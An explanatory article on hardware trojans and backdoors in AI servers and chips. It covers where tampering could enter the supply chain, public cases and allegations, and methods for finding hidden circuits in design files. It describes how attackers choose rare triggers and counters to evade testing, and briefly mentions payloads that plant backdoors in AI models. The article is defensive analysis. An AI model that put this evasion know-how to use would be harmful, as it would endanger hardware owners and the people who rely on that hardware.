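# Hardware backdoors and hidden tracking in AI chips: how they can be detected, and the limits of US checks

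## What is a hardware backdoor, and where could one enter an AI server?

A hardware backdoor is a hidden means of accessing or controlling a device that is located in its circuits or its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. It remains even if a server's owner wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system. AI servers are a particular worry because they process valuable models and data and contain parts from many companies in several countries. US officials are suspicious of Chinese parts in American data centers, and Chinese officials suspect that the US has hidden functions in chips from NVIDIA, the leading US designer of AI processors.

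### Backdoors, trojans and functions with a double use

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It usually has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then performs. The trigger might be a certain number at an input, a counter reaching a set value or a rise in temperature, and a competent attacker picks one that ordinary testing will almost never produce. If the trigger is one specific 64-bit number, a tester who fed the chip a billion random numbers a second would need about 585 years, on average, to hit it. For AI processors, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) mentions payloads that corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information.

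A hardware trojan can also be a backdoor, but each can exist without the other. A trojan that spoils arithmetic is not a backdoor, because it gives nobody access. A secret password in firmware is a backdoor, but it isn't a hardware trojan because it doesn't change any circuit.

Other functions have legitimate uses too. Telemetry is data that a device reports about its own state, such as temperature, load or location. A tracker reveals where a device is. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the device remotely. None of these has to be secret, and data center operators pay for telemetry because it helps them spot failing parts. Such a function becomes a backdoor when the buyer does not know that it exists or who else can use it.

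### Inside an AI server

The compute die at the center is a thin piece of silicon carrying transistors, the tiny switches that engineers combine into logic gates. According to NVIDIA's description of its 2026 platform, Vera Rubin, each Rubin GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computation) has two compute dies and 336 billion transistors. A trojan can be very small by comparison. *Chip Backdoors*, a trade-press article in Semiconductor Engineering, cites a 2016 University of Michigan attack that needed as little as one gate.

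Each GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, in stacks beside the compute dies. A package holds the dies and memory together and connects them to the circuit board.

The GPU also contains a small security processor. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page for driver developers, describes the one in Hopper and Blackwell, the two NVIDIA generations before Rubin. It starts from read-only memory fixed in the silicon, runs independently of the server's main processor, and verifies the signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it. It also gives access to settings, or "knobs", that change the GPU's behavior without a firmware update, and a changed setting can persist across restarts. The documented knobs are mundane, such as error correction and virtualization. Still, anyone who controlled this processor would have a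 say in everything the GPU runs. A separate chip, the external root of trust, starts even earlier and controls the flash memory that holds the firmware, according to a participant in the NVIDIA developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*

In Vera Rubin, each board holds two GPUs and one central processor. A compute tray holds two boards, and a rack holds 18 trays, for a total of 72 GPUs.

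Servers also carry a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets operators control the machine remotely. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, says a BMC works separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down. The National Security Agency (NSA) describes BMC firmware as "highly privileged" and warns that attackers could use it to control a server while bypassing traditional security tools. Because the BMC is designed to let operators turn a server off remotely, an attacker who controlled it could use it as a kill switch.

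Network cards connect the tray to the rest of the data center. A Vera Rubin tray also has a BlueField-4, a data processing unit with 64 processor cores. It handles networking, storage, telemetry and security independently of the main processor's software. Security software on the main processor can therefore monitor little or nothing of what several other computers in the same tray do.

Data travels between racks as light through optical fiber, and an optical transceiver at each end converts between electrical signals and light. Each transceiver contains a laser, a signal processor, and a microcontroller with its own firmware, according to Quinn's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*. Chinese manufacturers have about 56% of world capacity for these modules, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical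 transceivers*. Quinn argues that a tampered module could plausibly disrupt traffic but could not spy, because large cloud companies encrypt data before it reaches the module and the module has no management connection to the outside. That seems right for encrypted links, but on an unencrypted link only the second reason applies. NVIDIA's newest switches have no pluggable modules and put most of the optics inside the switch chip's package, where a technician cannot remove a suspect part.

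Most of these components run code. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.1*, the firmware release notes for its DGX B200 server, has about two dozen entries, including power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, switches from Broadcom, signal repeaters from Astera Labs, network adapters from Intel, and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. When the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, wrote a component rule in July 2026, it had to define which parts contain logic, and it chose a broad definition. Mondaq's *FCC Tightens Equipment Rules* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any component that uses digital techniques and timing signals above 9,000 cycles per second. That excludes a lens or a heat sink but includes nearly everything else in the server.

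### From licensed block to loading dock

No single company makes an AI chip from start to finish. Engineers at the design house, such as NVIDIA, begin with a specification and a list of licensed circuit blocks, which are ready-made designs that other firms sell for standard tasks. A vendor could include an undocumented function in its block. Jason Oberg of the chip-security firm Cycuity told Semiconductor Engineering that buyers get little insight into the security of such blocks.

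The engineers then write their own circuits as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between the chip's small internal stores at each clock tick. A disloyal engineer could add a few lines here, and so could an integrator, a contractor who joins the blocks together. *CITADEL* (2026), a paper that uses language models to produce trojans for testing detectors, assumes an honest designer, an honest foundry and a hostile integrator. Matthew Hicks of Virginia Tech, one of the researchers behind the 2016 attack, considers tampering much easier at this stage than at the foundry, because design work is so similar to writing software.

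Design software turns the code into a netlist (a list of the chip's logic gates and their connections) and then into a layout (the geometric drawing for the factory). *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) goes through each of these steps. A compromised synthesis tool could insert gates while translating the code, and a compromised verification tool could fail to report them. The software also adds test structures designed to give access to the chip. Scan chains expose its internal state, and a JTAG port lets engineers debug finished silicon. An undisclosed port would be a backdoor, and a disclosed one can become a backdoor if someone finds a way to reopen it after the factory has locked it.

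Hashmat and colleagues count 717 possible attacks through design software and rate 60 of them as highly feasible. They reached 717 by combining categories in a taxonomy, not by counting incidents, and the three attacks they carried out were against open-source tools. But Cadence, one of the big commercial vendors, acknowledges that its products include open-source components and that attackers might exploit flaws in them.

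A layout consists largely of standard cells, small pre-drawn circuits that each do one simple job. The foundry or a specialist vendor may supply the cell library, which gives an outsider influence over the chip before the design is finished. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) considers a supplier who alters the inside of a cell but preserves its normal function and timing data. A netlist refers to cells by name, so the alteration would not show up there.

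Next, the foundry manufactures the dies. Most design houses have no advanced factory of their own, so they send their design files to an outside foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) identifies who could exploit this: the foundry itself, a single rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the files on the way. Hicks points out that building foundries in the United States would reduce the number of possible attackers but would not remove the risk from insiders.

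A packaging company joins the dies to the memory, and it could swap a die or secretly add another. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, also lists counterfeit parts and unauthorized extra production as risks of outsourcing.

Server makers then mount the packages on boards along with the BMC, power supplies and network cards. NVIDIA says Taiwan's largest server makers are building Vera Rubin systems at scale and that the rack design has more than 80 partners. An assembler could compromise a server without any skill in chip design by soldering on an extra component, substituting a part or loading altered firmware. Anyone with enough time alone with the crate during shipping could attempt the same.

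A server remains exposed after delivery because updates can change its code. A complete update of the DGX B200's main tray replaces code in many of its parts and takes about 85 minutes when an operator updates them in sequence. A vendor, or a thief with the vendor's signing keys, could use an update to add a function years after an inspector had passed the hardware.

### When a flaw and a backdoor look the same

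A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use. It can be identical to a deliberate backdoor, so finding an opening does not show that someone put it there on purpose.

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines the NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. One of its modules receives configuration requests and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator, including units that read and write memory. Each 50-bit request contains an address, data and two control bits, but no field for the sender's privileges. The code permanently sets the module's "ready" signal to yes. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 requests the researchers sent. Thirty reached the internal units, and the last, which had an unused address, went to a dummy.

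Perhaps the designers expected the surrounding chip to filter requests, which would make the missing check a reasonable design choice. If another company then builds the accelerator into a chip without a filter, and untrusted software can reach the module, the same code is a vulnerability. If a designer had omitted the check so that an accomplice could use the gap, it would be a backdoor. Nothing suggests this about NVDLA, and Hasan and colleagues conclude only that the module depends on protection elsewhere. The code would be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the circuit, such as design reviews, internal messages or traces of someone using the gap. The owner has to close the gap either way, and intent matters mainly when one government accuses another country's companies.

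### Whom does the buyer distrust?

*CIPHR* adopts a "zero-trust" model, in which any company in the supply chain might be compromised. John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that applying this model thoroughly to hardware is still too much work. So buyers have to decide whom they distrust most. That choice largely determines whether they can have a golden reference, which is a chip or design known to be clean, to compare others with.

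**The foundry.** If the buyer trusts the design house, a golden reference may exist, because the design house still has the layout it sent to the foundry. An inspector can compare a finished chip with that layout. An inspector can also take a few chips apart and, if they prove clean, use measurements of them as the standard for the rest. But design houses guard their layouts closely, so an ordinary GPU buyer is unlikely to see one. And if the foundry supplied the cell library, part of the reference comes from the company being checked.

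**The designer.** The suspect can be the company that designed the chip, as NVIDIA is for Beijing and a Chinese company that designs its own transceivers is for Washington. A trojan would then be in the layout and in every chip made from it, so comparing a chip with the layout, or ten thousand chips with one another, would show no differences. There is no golden reference because no clean version ever existed. Inspectors can still use the specification, but specifications describe what a chip should do and rarely list everything it must not do. Inspectors therefore have to search for functions without a documented purpose, in a design that the suspect may refuse to hand over. A design house that distrusts the vendor of a licensed block has the same problem on a smaller scale.

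If the suspect is the **assembler or shipper**, the chips may be fine, and the doubt concerns the board, added parts and firmware. Inspectors have comparatively many references to check these against: board drawings, parts lists, and the manufacturer's record of approved firmware. An operator can check the firmware against that record through attestation, in which a device signs a statement about the firmware and hardware it is running. The main difficulty is that two untampered servers can differ. The DGX B200 notes, for example, cover power supplies of two makes and drives from three manufacturers, so the inspector has to know which differences the manufacturer approved. The reference values for NVIDIA's systems come from NVIDIA, so they are useful against a dishonest assembler but of almost no use to a buyer who suspects NVIDIA.

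## What has been found in real hardware, and what has only been alleged?

The public cases differ mainly in how much outsiders can check. In each of two chips, researchers found an undocumented function, worked out how to operate it and published their method. Other cases rest on leaked documents or officials' statements to reporters. The two accusations most relevant to AI servers, against the server maker Supermicro and NVIDIA's H20 chip, came with no technical evidence that outsiders could test.

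### Functions that researchers found inside chips

The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the buyer configures after purchase. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a way to read a customer's design back out of the chip. Its US maker Actel, which Microsemi later bought, had advertised that nobody could do this "via JTAG or any other method".

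The researchers first listed the commands in normal use, which they took from files generated by Actel's development software for sending commands through the JTAG port. They then built a test board, tried the other possible commands and measured the length of the data register behind each one. A length of more than one bit meant that the chip did something with the command, and many of the unlisted commands had registers longer than that. Some of the registers could not be overwritten and held values unique to each chip, which suggested that the factory had written and then locked them.

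Skorobogatov and Woods measured the chip's power use, a side channel (a physical trace of computation), to learn what the unknown commands did. One command required a 128-bit key, and the chip masked the power signal of this key check about as well as that of the customer's own passkey. They estimated that ordinary power analysis would take about 2,000 years to recover the key, but they recovered it in about a day with a more sensitive sensor of their own design. The key unlocked the frozen registers and gave access to the customer's design. The whole scan took two weeks.

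Microsemi at first told SecurityWeek that it could neither confirm nor deny the result, because the researchers had not shared their equipment or setup details. On 31 May 2012 it gave a fuller response, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier added to his Schneier on Security post *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). The company said that its chips had an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, but that it disabled this facility in all the chips it shipped. It also said that nobody could enter the facility without the customer's passcode, and that the strictest security setting blocked access even with the passcode. The researchers replied that the key was the same across four product families, and that Microsemi did not tell customers they had to set a special fuse before their passcode protected the facility. Skorobogatov later wrote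 in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with the team and confirmed that the access was through the factory test interface.

The function existed, but its purpose is disputed. In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), security researcher Robert Graham argued that chip designers often buy their JTAG circuitry as a ready-made block, and bet that Actel knew of the function but thought of it as a debugging feature. Skorobogatov and Woods call it deliberate, because files in Actel's free design software refer to it as part of the chip's security scheme. It could be both. A function with its own 128-bit key and a masked power signal is very unlikely to be an oversight, but engineers often build in test access on purpose. Whatever the motive, "hardware backdoor" is a fair name for it, because Actel had told buyers that no such path existed. In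 an update, Graham accepted that a reader had made a strong case against Actel's marketing.

The headlines blamed China, where the chip was said to be made. Skorobogatov denies accusing Chinese manufacturers, although a letter on the same web page describes an American military chip "manufactured in China", and Graham blames the researchers for the focus on China. The technical evidence suggests that the factory was not the source. A foundry that secretly added a circuit would have had no obvious way to add support for it to the designer's software. Graham also thought a function this complex would be prohibitively hard to add during manufacturing, though a factory might be able to switch on something the designers had meant to leave off.

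Attackers exploited the other examined function before any researcher knew about it. Around the start of 2023, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, noticed odd traffic on its office Wi-Fi and traced it to spyware on dozens of employees' iPhones. The campaign, which Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation, began with an iMessage attachment that worked without any action by the phone's owner. It used four previously unknown flaws, of which three were ordinary software bugs and the fourth involved the chip itself.

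Recent iPhones have a hardware barrier around the most sensitive memory, which should hold even against an intruder who can already write to the core of the operating system. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) found that the attackers bypassed it by writing data, a destination address and a short check value to a set of control registers that Apple's firmware did not use. The Kaspersky team could not find the registers' addresses in Apple's device listings, public source code, operating system or coprocessor firmware. Most of the addresses fell between two ranges belonging to the coprocessor that manages the phone's GPU, and the attack code began by writing to the GPU's power control. When the researchers accessed the registers, that coprocessor crashed.

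The feature was present in five generations of iPhone chip, from the A12 to the A16, and in the M1 chip for Macs. Larin and colleagues guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had meant it for debugging or testing, or that it was there by mistake. In January 2024 they added a correction from the hardware hacker Hector Martin, who had recognized the supposed secret check value as an error-correcting code, a standard protection against random bit errors. That suggests the feature was a tool for writing directly to the chip's cache (its small, fast working memory), which makes a debugging purpose more plausible. The attackers could perhaps have found the check value by trial and error, but the correction does not explain how they knew where the registers were, what each one did and in which order to use them.

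Kaspersky is a Russian company and the attack targeted its own staff, so it is not a neutral source, although it did not say who was responsible. This hardly matters here, because Kaspersky published the addresses and the algorithm, Martin could correct the analysis from outside, and Apple blocked access to the registers after Kaspersky reported them. The political accusation is much weaker. In June 2023 the FSB, Russia's security service, accused Apple of helping the NSA to hack iPhones. *Russia says US hacked thousands of iPhones in spy plot; Apple denies* reports that the FSB provided no evidence that Apple had cooperated or even known. SecurityWeek's *Apple Denies Helping US Government Hack Russian iPhones* reports Apple's answer that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor in a product. Apple said this six months before Kaspersky made the hardware feature public, so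 the denial does not explain the feature.

### Documents and officials' accounts

The best-documented tampering by a government took place in shipping. In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter item from June 2010 that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. In it, an NSA manager explained that the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets abroad, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" and sent them on. Photographs showed workers opening a carton with Cisco's logo. Cisco said that it did not work with any government to weaken its products, and its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama. The newsletter item is strong evidence that the practice existed because it is the agency's own description of its work. However, it is unclear from the newsletter whether the implants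 were extra parts or changed firmware, and no outsider appears to have published an examination of an altered machine.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US specialists had found undeclared communication devices in Chinese-made energy equipment. The specialists routinely take apart power grid equipment to check its security. According to two people familiar with the matter, some solar inverters, which convert a panel's output for the grid, contained radios that the product documents did not list, and some batteries contained cellular radios. The sources would not name the manufacturers, and Reuters could not determine how many devices the specialists had examined. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called smears against China's infrastructure achievements.

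An undeclared radio matters because it could let commands bypass the owner's firewall. But inverters often have radios for monitoring and updates, and a manufacturer might fit one board to several models and forget to list a part. The US Department of Energy acknowledged that such functions might not be malicious. An outsider cannot tell a backdoor from a documentation error without a model number, a photograph or a recording of what the radio sent.

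In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server supply chain said they knew of it. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with chips from NVIDIA and AMD. Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but one source described a 2024 case with smaller devices hidden inside the servers, and others had seen pictures or videos of resellers removing them. Dell said it was unaware of any such program, and Supermicro declined to discuss its security practices.

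The account relies on anonymous sources, but there are several and they are consistent with one another. It gives Beijing a real reason for suspicion, since a US agency that hides a tracker in a server is doing more or less what Chinese officials fear. But it is poor evidence that NVIDIA's chips contain a hidden location function, because an agency that could use one would have less need to hide a battery-powered tracker in the server.

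### Allegations without public proof

Bloomberg Businessweek published the most famous accusation of hardware tampering in October 2018. Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported that Chinese military operatives had got chips about the size of a grain of rice onto Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories. The chips supposedly gave the attackers access through the BMC, the server's remote-management computer, and the boards supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The reporters cited 17 people, nearly all anonymous.

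Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro then hired an outside investigations firm, which tested samples of its boards, including some of the type in the story, and found no malicious hardware. This result is helpful but not decisive, because Supermicro chose and paid the firm, and the firm tested only samples. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in February 2021 with more former officials as sources.

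Later in 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant of this general kind, so the attack is workable. But in eight years nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, an X-ray with a traceable origin, or a capture of the implant's traffic. If about 30 companies had received altered boards, someone other than Bloomberg's sources should have had one to show. The missing evidence is a stronger reason to doubt the scale Bloomberg reported than to doubt that any such board existed.

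The accusation against NVIDIA concerns the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company designed to comply with US export rules for China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translates the notice, such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and no formal cybersecurity review had begun.

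To support its allegation, the CAC pointed out that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and it cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The lawmakers' proposals included the Chip Security Act. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the bill had not advanced since its introduction that May. If anything, a bill to require a function suggests that its sponsors thought current chips lacked it, or at least could not be relied on to have it. A White House plan from July 2025, published about a week before the summons, supports the CAC's case slightly better because it mentioned using "new and existing location verification features". The experts' claim, even if correct, shows only that NVIDIA could build such a function. To show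 that the H20 contains one, the CAC would need to identify a circuit, a piece of firmware or a message that the chip sends, and its notice identified none of them.

NVIDIA denied the charge the same day, telling reporters that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Taken literally, that statement does not rule out a tracker, because a chip can report its location without letting anyone control it. The company went further in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, whose title covers most of the concerns the CAC had raised.

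NVIDIA mostly argued there that such functions would be a bad idea. It said that hackers could take over a kill switch, that owners could not control a permanent hardware flaw, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found basic flaws. It also distinguished hardwired controls from optional software like a phone's "remote wipe", which the user controls. These arguments are reasonable, and NVIDIA has a strong commercial motive to keep backdoors out of its chips. But the same motive would lead it to deny a backdoor if there were one, and it published no independent test or design material that would let a skeptic check its claim.

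An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster then claimed that NVIDIA's chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor, and the newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and security work. Later that month, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated that the H20 had no backdoor, as 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle.

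Sixteen months after the summons, the CAC has published no test result and no finding against the chip. China's purchasing policy is only weak evidence of a backdoor. When China restricted imports of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, observers quoted in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) suggested that its motives included supporting domestic chipmakers and bargaining with Washington, as well as security. NVIDIA now openly operates a system for verifying where its chips are, and Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026) reports that the company will require foreign cloud providers to use it. This supports the experts' claim that location checks are feasible, but it doesn't show whether the H20 contains a hidden circuit.

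Washington is also suspicious of Chinese optical transceivers, and here too there appears to be no published evidence that anyone has found a malicious function in one. The case for restricting them rests on what a supplier could do.

### How much the record can support

| Case | Public evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3, 2012 | Published laboratory work; Microsemi confirmed a test interface | Hidden access existed; nobody has shown a spying purpose |
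| Apple A12 to A16, 2023 | Published analysis of a real attack; Apple blocked the registers | Attackers used an undocumented feature; how they learned of it is unknown |
| NSA interception, 2010 | Leaked internal account and photographs | The NSA added implants during shipping |
| Chinese inverters and batteries, 2025 | Anonymous sources | Some probably had undeclared radios; purpose unknown |
| US trackers in AI servers, 2025 | Several anonymous sources, some of whom saw images | US authorities probably tracked some shipments; nothing about the chips |
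| Supermicro boards, 2018 | Anonymous sources; no board | Very little |
| NVIDIA H20, 2025 | Unnamed experts and US policy proposals | Such functions are feasible; nothing about the H20 itself |
| Chinese optical transceivers | None | A supplier could tamper with them |

Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious circuit added at a foundry in a commercial AI chip. Neither of the two functions that researchers found inside silicon looks like a foundry's work, because Actel's software contained traces of the first and the second was probably a debugging tool. The confirmed government tampering happened to finished equipment.

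This clean record is weak evidence that AI chips haven't been tampered with, because few people have looked. Suppose a foundry insider had altered one chip in every thousand, and inspectors took apart 100 chips at random using a method that never missed an alteration. They would still have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Someone who had thought this scenario 20% likely before the inspection should lower that only to about 18%. A less reliable method would justify an even smaller change.

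If the designer put the function in every chip, examining one chip would be enough to find it, but the difficulty is knowing where to look. The iPhone is among the most closely studied devices in the world. Apple began selling phones with the A12 chip in 2018, but the hidden registers weren't publicly known for about five years, and Kaspersky found them only because someone had used them against Kaspersky staff. There is no public record of anyone checking a modern AI GPU circuit by circuit.

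The lack of reported cases is better evidence that backdoors have not been used than that they do not exist. Cloud companies run very large numbers of AI chips and would probably notice if many of them shut down together or began contacting an unknown server. But a trojan that had not yet been triggered would produce no such signs.

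## Can a hidden circuit be found in the design files?

A dormant trojan gives no sign in a running server. But if a designer or supplier added it, its gates are in the design files, and an engineer who has the register-transfer code or the netlist can look for them before a factory makes the chip. Engineers can simulate the design, search for logic that rarely switches, track where secret data goes, prove properties of the circuit, or train a classifier on examples of trojans.

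### Simulation and the odds of hitting a trigger

A simulator is software that imitates the circuit one clock cycle at a time. It needs the design and a testbench, a program that feeds in values and compares the outputs with what the specification requires. Chip companies already simulate heavily to catch ordinary bugs. Simulation reveals a trojan only if some test sets off the trigger and the payload then changes something the testbench checks.

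The odds that random input sets off a trojan depend mostly on how many bits its trigger has to match. A trojan triggered by three particular bytes in a row has 24 bits to match, so random input has a 2^-24 chance of setting it off each cycle, or about six in a hundred million. A tester would need about 17 million cycles on average, which takes 17 milliseconds at a billion cycles a second. Simulators are far slower than chips, but one running at 10,000 cycles a second would still need only about half an hour.

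Each extra byte multiplies the wait by 256. For an eight-byte (64-bit) trigger, the wait is 585 years with the faster tester, as noted earlier, and about 58 million years with the slow simulator.

An attacker can also trigger the hidden circuit without any particular input, by using a counter that starts when the chip does. If the counter triggers the circuit after 2^40 cycles, a chip running at a billion cycles a second reaches that point in 18 minutes. The slow simulator would take about three and a half years.

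### How VeriChat found a planted trojan

VeriChat, an AI assistant for hardware engineers built at the University of Florida, can run several of these checks on an uploaded design. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on an S-box, a small lookup circuit used in AES encryption. After a three-byte trigger, the trojan in the demonstration sends the secret key out through a status light, one bit per cycle for eight cycles.

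In the demonstration, the user uploads the file and asks for a full security analysis. A syntax check finds no errors. A synthesis tool then turns the code into gates, and the assistant flags seven flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) that a plain S-box does not need. It writes a testbench with 12 random bytes, a near miss of the trigger and the trigger itself, and the simulated circuit leaks the key. Finally, a formal verification tool finds a case in which the status light comes on when it should stay off. The assistant took three attempts to write a suitable property for this check.

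According to Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors*, the same team designed, planted and found the trojan. They also hid it badly, giving its registers names like "trojan_armed" and "trig_cnt" and leaving the trigger bytes readable in the code. The assistant wrote those bytes into its testbench and built the formal property around the same sequence, while the random part of the test deliberately avoided them. So the simulation and the formal check confirmed a suspected trigger without having to find an unknown one.

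Counting surplus flip-flops is more promising because it doesn't depend on the trigger. But it works here because engineers know exactly what an S-box should contain. An outsider doesn't know how many flip-flops a GPU with hundreds of billions of transistors should have, so seven extra would go unnoticed.

### Logic that hardly ever switches

If ordinary tests never set off a trigger, part of the circuit stays idle. Engineers who have the design and a good set of tests can search for idle parts without guessing the trigger. In 2010, Hicks and colleagues used an early version of this method, called unused circuit identification (UCI), to flag circuitry that never affected an output during the tests as suspect. The survey *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) lists both this work and a reply titled "Defeating UCI" in its references.

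Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain the weakness in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*. An attacker can design the trojan so that some ordinary test exercises its logic without meeting the full trigger condition. Later searches looked for states that tests never reach, or for wires with unusually little influence on the outputs. These searches miss trojans whose triggers depend on a sequence of events.

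Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) combine the search with formal proof in *Design for Assurance*. Their method uses ordinary verification tools to extract statements about which signals switch, then tries to prove them. If a signal that looked constant can change, the conditions that make it change may be the trigger. Hu and colleagues recovered trigger conditions this way.

Chips without backdoors also contain a lot of logic that is rarely active. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) gives as examples test circuits and clock gating, which stops the clock in idle parts of a chip to save power. An engineer has to examine each of these and rule it out.

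### Following secret data

Information-flow tracking checks whether secret data can reach an output it shouldn't. The engineer supplies the design, a list of secrets and a list of forbidden destinations. The tool marks each secret bit and works out, gate by gate, which other signals it can influence. It then reports any path from a secret to a forbidden destination.

For the S-box, the engineer would mark the key and forbid it from reaching the status light. A tool that checks every possible input, rather than only those in one simulated run, could find this leak even if the engineer didn't know the three bytes. The engineer also has to allow legitimate flows, since encrypted output always depends on the key.

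The method misses whatever the engineer did not think to describe. For example, rules that cover only secrecy will not catch a trojan that shuts the chip down. Duque Antón and colleagues note that the method also misses leaks through physical side channels such as power use, because the data never appears at a logical output. Listing the secrets is also hard. Hasan and colleagues say the list for an AI accelerator should include model parameters, intermediate results and data in memory. They add that engineers have traditionally drawn up such lists by hand or started from a predefined set.

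### Proof for every possible input

In formal verification, a solver treats the inputs as unknowns. Given the design and a precise statement about it, the solver either proves that the statement always holds or produces a counterexample. In principle, this removes the problem of rare triggers, because the proof has to cover every case, including a 64-bit trigger.

In practice the number of possible states grows so fast that engineers often settle for bounded model checking, which covers only a fixed number of cycles, as VeriChat did. A proof that covers 100 cycles gives no assurance about a counter that triggers a hidden circuit after 1,000. Engineers can instead prove that a design is equivalent to a golden reference, a version they already trust, but they rarely have one.

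Duque Antón and colleagues found a way around both problems for what they call non-interfering accelerators, in which each result depends only on the current input and not on earlier ones. They compare the design with itself:

1. The solver gets two copies of the design and feeds both the same inputs, but it can start each copy in any internal state. A starting state can stand for any history, so a trojan may be armed in one copy and dormant in the other.
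2. The solver checks whether the signals that the inputs affect within one cycle are the same in both copies. It then moves on to the signals that those affect in the next cycle, and continues until it finds no new ones. A difference points to a possible payload.
3. The method lists any signals that the inputs never reach. A trojan driven only by a timer could be among them.

This method detected every trojan with a sequential trigger in the accelerators on Trust-Hub, the main public collection of trojan-infected circuits. A sequential trigger depends on a series of events. The method also covers payloads that leak information through power use, because these still have to change some signal in the code.

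The method doesn't cover trojans that react to a single input value, since both copies would react identically. Duque Antón and colleagues leave those to other techniques. The larger problem for AI chips is that a GPU runs programs and keeps data between operations, so two trojan-free copies with different histories will often behave differently. The proof might suit some of a GPU's smaller blocks, such as an encryption engine, but not the whole chip.

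### Classifiers

A machine-learning classifier usually learns which patterns go with trojans by training on designs labeled clean or infected. It then labels new designs, or individual gates within them. Classifiers handle large designs well and don't need a golden reference or a specification. But they can't guarantee a correct result, and they are most likely to miss trojans that differ from the ones they trained on.

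PEARL, from the University of Missouri, uses general-purpose language models to look for trojans in a design's source code, sometimes after showing them a few examples. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, PEARL reached up to 97% accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91% with DeepSeek-V2 on circuits from Trust-Hub and an older academic set called ISCAS. Accuracy combines missed trojans and false alarms in one figure, so an engineer can't use it to predict how many of each to expect.

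*TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar approach and reports precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of trojans found) separately. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100% on both with the original code. When the code was altered, Gemini still scored 100% on both, but GPT-4o's recall fell to 85.7%. Even with the original code, the two models identified less than half of the lines in the payloads. All of these language models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably read the code better.

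TROJAN-GUARD, from the University of Connecticut, converts a design's code into a graph of which signals depend on which others, and a neural network classifies the graph. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.66% precision and 92.30% recall. Those scores are good, but they come from a test set in which most designs were infected.

### When almost every block is clean

The TROJAN-GUARD dataset has 51 designs, 40 infected and 11 clean. Each test used nine infected designs and two clean ones. Thorat and colleagues describe this distribution as balanced, but a program that called every design infected would have scored 82% precision and 100% recall.

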